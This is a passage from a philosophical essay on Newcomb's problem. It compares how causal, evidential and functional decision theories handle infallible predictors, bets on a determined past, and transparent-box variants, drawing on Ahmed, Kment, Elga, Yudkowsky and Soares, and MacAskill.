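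One could object that, because of the seven-second gap, Jones isn't about to choose M if the pattern hasn't appeared, so his chance of the million may already have gone. Ahmed answers that Jones could have waited and pressed M later, after the pattern had appeared. But that opportunity may come before the prediction, and no causalist denies that you can influence a prediction before the predictor makes it. Neal requires ample time for thought *after* the boxes are filled because earlier deliberation might affect the prediction. If Jones's deliberation can bring on the pattern, CDT also gives him a reason to deliberate in a way that does.

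Ahmed also offers a version in which the pattern is only *nearly* always present before someone presses M. Jones could then press M without the pattern and get nothing, but Ahmed thinks this possibility is too remote to count as an opportunity. He compares two locked rooms, one with a padlock to which Jones has no key and the other with a combination lock that has 100 million settings. Nobody would say that Jones has an opportunity to leave the second room just because he might hit on the right number. This fits Ahmed's view of infallibility, in which the step from near-certainty to certainty also makes no practical difference.

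A causalist can still resist the argument by holding the past fixed. In F4 the chip detected nothing, so if Jones had pressed M, he would have got nothing, and he therefore had no opportunity to get the million. Ahmed grants this but replies that the same reasoning applies to F1. The chip detected nothing there either, so if Jones had chosen McCain, Black would not have intervened and the vote would have counted. The causalist must then say that Jones *could* have voted for McCain, which contradicts the usual account of the case. Ahmed claims only that if Jones has no opportunity to vote for McCain in F1, he has an opportunity to get the million in F4. A causalist who doesn't rely on Frankfurt's argument can reject both parts of this conditional.

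Ahmed then asks whether lacking an opportunity in the causalist's sense excuses someone. Suppose Black waits until Jones has decided, and will force him to vote for Obama if he has decided on McCain. Even with the past held fixed, Jones could not have voted for McCain, yet he still seems responsible if he voted for Obama wholeheartedly. Ahmed suggests, only as a sketch, that two-boxers may be responsible for their poverty in the same way. He notes that Jones doesn't know about Black, whereas a two-boxer may know that she can't get the million. Infallibility matters to that difference, because someone who has settled on two boxes can be certain that the opaque box is empty only if she is certain that the predictor was right.

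Ahmed's last example comes from the philosopher William MacAskill. The opaque box holds either nothing or a wish that would save a million terminally ill children, and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. MacAskill would leave the gum. Ahmed is inclined to agree, and thinks it reasonable to blame anyone who takes it. But because the gum is worth so little compared with the children's lives, even a tiny suspicion that the choice might affect what is in the opaque box is enough for a causalist to leave the gum too. The example counts against CDT only for someone who is sure that the choice has no such influence and would still leave the gum.

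## Does certainty favour evidential or functional decision theory?

Ahmed's work on determinism, in two papers from 2013 and a book from 2014, poses a harder problem for causalists than his thesis about infallibility. It describes bets in which CDT seems to give plainly bad advice to someone who thinks that the past determines what she will do. If the advice is bad, that supports EDT, but it also supports any other theory that handles the bets better. The best-known rival to EDT that also recommends taking one box is functional decision theory (FDT).

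### A bet on the past

Weirich (2015), reviewing Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, describes the simplest case. Alice is highly confident that her choice is free yet determined. She must take one of two bets on the proposition P that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Alice wins $10 | Alice loses $1 |
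| Bet 2 | Alice wins $1 | Alice loses $10 |

Bet 1 is $9 better than Bet 2 whether P is true or false, and nothing Alice does now affects the past, so CDT recommends Bet 1. If c is her credence in P, Bet 1 is worth 10c − (1 − c) = 11c − 1 and Bet 2 is worth c − 10(1 − c) = 11c − 10. The difference is $9 whatever c is, just as two-boxing is always $1,000 ahead of one-boxing.

Now suppose Alice is certain that the past determines her choice. If she takes Bet 1, the past did not cause her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. EDT recommends Bet 2, and Ahmed thinks this is obviously right. Kment agrees in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* and compares Bet 1 to a bet that you are not taking that very bet.

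EDT can prefer Bet 2 even if Alice isn't certain that the past determines her choice. Let d be her credence that it does, whichever bet she takes. Bet 1 still loses $1 for sure, because P is false if she takes it, while Bet 2 has an expected value of d − 10(1 − d) dollars. EDT therefore prefers Bet 2 once d exceeds 9/11, or about 82%, and its preference doesn't change when d reaches 100%.

Weirich likens the case to Newcomb's problem with an inerrant predictor, and a causalist can answer both in the same way. Taking Bet 1 shows Alice that P is false, but given that P is false, Bet 2 would have lost her $10. The betting case may be harder to dismiss because a past that leads to Bet 2 under the laws of nature cannot lead to Bet 1, whereas a predictor who is certainly right might still have been wrong. So a causalist could concede that Alice should take Bet 2 and still take both boxes when the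 predictor merely happens to be right.

Ahmed's other bet concerns the laws of nature. Alice is nearly certain of a deterministic theory L and must either affirm or deny it, caring only about being right. She should surely affirm it. But causalists hold the past fixed when they compare her options. If affirming L would be correct, then L and the actual past together determine that she affirms it. Had she denied it, given the same past, L would have been false and her denial would also have been correct. So affirming is never correct when denying would be incorrect, and CDT never prefers it, however good the evidence for L. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* attributes such problems to the standard theory of counterfactuals. On that theory, if anything in the present of a deterministic world were different, either the laws would be violated or the distant past would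 be different.

### Can causal decision theory handle the bets?

Kment proposes a hybrid of EDT and CDT. He thinks you should judge each option on the assumption that it is compatible with everything your decision doesn't affect, including the past and the laws. If Alice takes Bet 1, that is compatible with those facts only if P is false, so she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, that is compatible with them only if P is true, so she wins $1. Kment's theory agrees with EDT if you are certain that facts outside your influence determine your act, and with CDT if you are certain that they don't. If you are unsure, it takes a weighted average.

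In Newcomb's problem, someone who is certain that outside facts determine her act should take one box, whether or not she is certain that the predictor is right. If she is instead certain that outside facts don't determine her act, she should take both boxes.

Kment considers an objection that he credits partly to Ahmed's paper on infallibility. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable and you think it 50% likely that the million is there. If you are certain that outside facts determine your act, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. If you are certain that they only make one of the acts 99.99% probable, the values are $500,000 and $501,000. The objection is that such a small difference should not matter so much. Kment replies that it also makes a large difference to what you should believe about the million. If both acts are possible whatever the past was like, assuming that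 one-boxing is possible does not change your credence in the million. If the past determines your act, one-boxing is possible only if you are going to do it, so assuming that it is possible raises your credence from 50% to 99%.

The reply explains the jump, but anyone who found the jump implausible may still find it so. Unlike the jump in the split answer, though, it doesn't depend on your becoming *certain* of anything. Suppose you are equally likely to take one box or two, whether or not outside facts determine your act. Kment's formula then favours one-boxing even if your credence that outside facts determine your act is only about one in 500. Few people could rule out determinism that firmly, so in practice his theory usually favours one-boxing.

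Sandgren and Williamson's *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* tries to keep more of CDT by distinguishing counterfactuals that are relevant to deliberation from those that aren't. As Kment explains their rule, Alice should ignore "if I took Bet 1, I would win $10", because she is certain that taking Bet 1 and winning would break the laws. She then compares losing $1 on Bet 1 with gaining $1 on Bet 2, and takes Bet 2.

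Solomon notes that they hope to keep two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem. Their rule causes no problem for a causalist if the predictor is only certain to be right, since a mistake would break no law. But if the laws guaranteed a correct prediction, the rule would seem to exclude both outcomes in which the predictor is wrong. The causalist would then compare $1,000,000 from one-boxing with $1,000 from two-boxing, and one-boxing would be the better choice.

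Kment also objects that the rule depends too heavily on certainty. Suppose the case also includes a coin that was tossed yesterday and is 60% likely to have landed tails. Bet 1 now pays $1 if P is true *or* the coin landed heads, and Bet 2 pays $1 if P is true *and* the coin landed tails. Alice can now win or lose either bet without breaking a law, so the rule excludes nothing and the revised theory recommends Bet 1. But if the past determines her choice, Bet 1 has a 40% chance of winning, because it wins only if the coin landed heads, while Bet 2 has a 60% chance, because it wins if the coin landed tails.

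In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren (2021) blame the usual way of assessing counterfactuals, rather than CDT, for the problem posed by the bet on the laws. According to Kment, they propose two remedies. One allows impossible scenarios in which you act differently although the past and the laws stay the same. The other denies that the bet is a genuine decision. Neither remedy gives a causalist a reason to take one box, because neither makes the predictor's past action depend on the choice.

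Adam Elga argued in 2022 that causalists can't have everything they want here. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* restates Elga's argument, which uses two problems about raising your hand. Let D be a deterministic theory that you are confident is true.

- **The law bet.** Raising your hand pays if D is true, and keeping it down pays if D is false.
- **The Newcomb bet.** You get a million if the past was such that, according to D, you would raise your hand. Keeping it down earns an extra thousand in any case.

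Elga assumes that when you suppose that you do an act, you should give no credence to D being true while you defy its prediction. To raise your hand in the law bet, you must think D is more likely to be true, supposing you raise it, than to be false, supposing you don't. In the Newcomb bet, you get the million whenever D is true, supposing you raise your hand, but can get it only if D is false, supposing you don't. The million is therefore more likely supposing you raise your hand, so if it is large enough compared with the thousand, you should raise your hand in the Newcomb bet too, which amounts to one-boxing.

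Fusco accepts the proof but denies that you must have the same credences in both problems by the time you act. As the prizes incline you toward an act, you become more confident that the laws predicted it. You can end up sure that you will raise your hand in the law bet and sure that you won't in the Newcomb bet. Two-boxing remains defensible because it stays a thousand ahead of one-boxing whatever you come to believe. Her answer doesn't seem to help with Alice's bet on the past, because if the past is held fixed, Bet 1 likewise stays $9 ahead of Bet 2 however Alice's credence in P shifts.

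### How functional decision theory takes one box

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose choosing as if you were fixing the output of your decision procedure wherever anyone runs or models it. They give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the world working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but you can't sensibly imagine them both working properly and giving different answers. A predictor with a good model of how you decide is like the second calculator. In their terms, her prediction *subjunctively depends* on the same function as your act.

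As Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, point out, FDT's formula looks just like CDT's. The difference is in what you hold fixed. CDT holds the prediction fixed when you imagine acting differently, and FDT lets it vary with your procedure. With a predictor who is 99% accurate, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. Suppose your procedure outputs one-boxing. The predictor's model very probably gave the same output, so there is a 99% chance that the million is there. The expected payoff is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000.
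2. Suppose it outputs two-boxing. There is now only a 1% chance that the million is there, and the expected payoff is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000.
3. One-boxing is the better output, so you take one box.

Someone who reasons this way can be almost sure that she will take one box, and so that the million is there. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she still shouldn't take the extra thousand, because to imagine taking both boxes, she has to imagine her procedure giving a different output, which the predictor would probably have foreseen too.

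If the predictor's model is perfect, FDT's expected payoffs are $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. These payoffs match EDT's at every level of accuracy, so moving from near-certainty to certainty makes no more difference under FDT than under EDT. Neither theory recommends one-boxing only when the predictor is certain to be right, so Ahmed's thesis can't decide between them. The bet on the past may not decide between them either, because whether the past leads Alice to take Bet 2 depends on what her decision procedure outputs, and so FDT plausibly recommends Bet 2 as well.

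### Certainty without a model

The two theories disagree when your reason for being certain of the prediction has nothing to do with how you decide. When the visitor from tomorrow vouches for the coin-tossing predictor, EDT recommends one box, because one-boxing is conclusive evidence of the million. But the coin toss didn't depend on your decision procedure. By Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, its result stays fixed when you imagine the procedure giving a different output, so FDT should recommend both boxes. Infallibility in Ahmed's sense is therefore enough for EDT to recommend one box, but not for FDT.

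Yudkowsky and Soares use a case with a similar structure against EDT. You hear a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. A predictor known to be honest finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how you would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. She sends the letter only if you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and won't pay. The letter explains all this. Once you receive it, paying is conclusive evidence that you have no termites, so EDT recommends paying. FDT recommends refusing, because your decision procedure affects whether you get the letter but not whether you have termites. People who would pay have termites just as often as people who wouldn't, and they also lose $1,000 whenever they don't have termites.

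Isaacs and Levinstein show that the disagreement can arise without an outside predictor or certainty about a prediction. In their example, John's captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, a light gives him a 90% reliable signal, red for tails and green for heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later signal red too, and his captors then erase his memory of the round. He sees red but doesn't know which round it is. If he pays, the red light becomes weaker evidence that he will be tortured, so EDT recommends paying, even though paying does nothing to protect him. CDT and FDT both recommend keeping the dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that EDT's verdict depends on a disputed view about how to treat evidence when you don't know what time it is.

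### When both boxes are transparent

Exact certainty does make a formal difference in one variant of Newcomb's problem. In this variant, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts the million in the second only if she predicts that you would take that box alone on seeing it full. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, explain that her prediction must be about what you would do on seeing the box full because, if she simply predicted how many boxes you would take, you could make her wrong every time by one-boxing only when the million was missing.

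Suppose you see the million. EDT takes what you see into account before comparing the acts, so it recommends taking $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000. FDT compares policies for what to do on seeing the million, taking into account how each would affect your chance of seeing it. The table assumes that you take both boxes if the second is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate the 99% case, and the other rows follow from their formulas.

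| Accuracy | EDT: take one box | EDT: take both | FDT: policy of taking one | FDT: policy of taking both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $990,010 | $11,000 |
| 99.9999% | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $999,999 | $1,001 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | undefined | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The entry is undefined because, if you see the million and are certain that the predictor was right, you must also be certain that you will take one box. Your credence that you will take both is then zero. The usual definition of conditional probability requires dividing by that zero, so two-boxing has no defined value under EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares's version of EDT excludes acts with probability zero, which leaves one-boxing as the only option.

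EDT then takes both boxes at 99.9999% and one at 100%, which looks like the split answer. But the switch happens because certainty removes two-boxing as an alternative, without making one-boxing any more attractive. Fusco notes that some treatments define conditional probabilities for events with probability zero. If such a treatment still counted the million as present, EDT would recommend two-boxing, which you are certain you won't do. Anyone who expected to follow that advice couldn't both be certain that the predictor was right and expect to see the million.

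The trouble comes from certainty about your own act. In the ordinary limit case, you are certain only that your act and the prediction match, so both acts remain possible. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same trouble without a predictor. Someone who is certain that she will take $1 rather than $100 can't use EDT to evaluate taking the $100. A little doubt may not help. If she thinks that she would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray disturbed her brain, and that she would then need a $1,000 check-up, EDT still recommends taking the $1.

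FDT avoids the undefined value, but this doesn't clearly favour it over evidential reasoning. MacDermott and colleagues attribute its one-boxing here to *updatelessness*, which means choosing a policy without first taking account of what you have seen. Updateless versions of EDT and CDT also take one box. FDT also requires you to consider what would happen if your procedure gave a different output. If the procedure in fact outputs one-boxing, it does so as a matter of logic, so any other output is impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory general account of how to reason about such impossibilities.

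### What if the predictor makes a mistake?

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes a case in which FDT's advice looks terrible because the predictor has made a mistake. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor simulated you and put the bomb on the left only if she predicted that you would go right. She errs once in a trillion trillion times. You can see the bomb, and in a note she tells you that she predicted you would go right. FDT recommends the left box. MacAskill thinks this is plainly wrong, since you know the left box will kill you and you could live by paying $100.

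Yudkowsky and Soares's defence of one-boxing with transparent boxes suggests a reply. People whose policy is to go left even if they see a bomb will almost never see one, and they save $100. With an error rate of 1 in 10²⁴, that policy has the better expected payoff unless you value your life at more than $10²⁶. MacAskill objects that you can already see the bomb, so you are no longer choosing a policy under that uncertainty.

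If the predictor were infallible, nobody with a policy of going left would ever see the bomb, and the objection would disappear. Someone might therefore accept FDT in the infallible case and reject it here. That resembles the split answer, but it is easier to defend, because a single error would put someone with that policy in front of a bomb. Ahmed's point about near-certainty helps FDT only if you already agree that you should compare policies.

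MacAskill also argues that FDT draws an arbitrary line between predictors and mere correlations. Suppose some physical trait makes people likely to one-box and also, by a blind mechanism, puts the million in their box. FDT recommends two boxes. If an agent instead looks for the trait and puts the million there herself, FDT would seem to recommend one box, although the correlation is just as strong. A defender can reply that FDT should recommend two boxes in both versions if the agent looks only at the trait and not at how you reason. But a trait could reveal more or less about someone's reasoning, so FDT needs a way to tell when a prediction depends on that reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out such dependencies is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.
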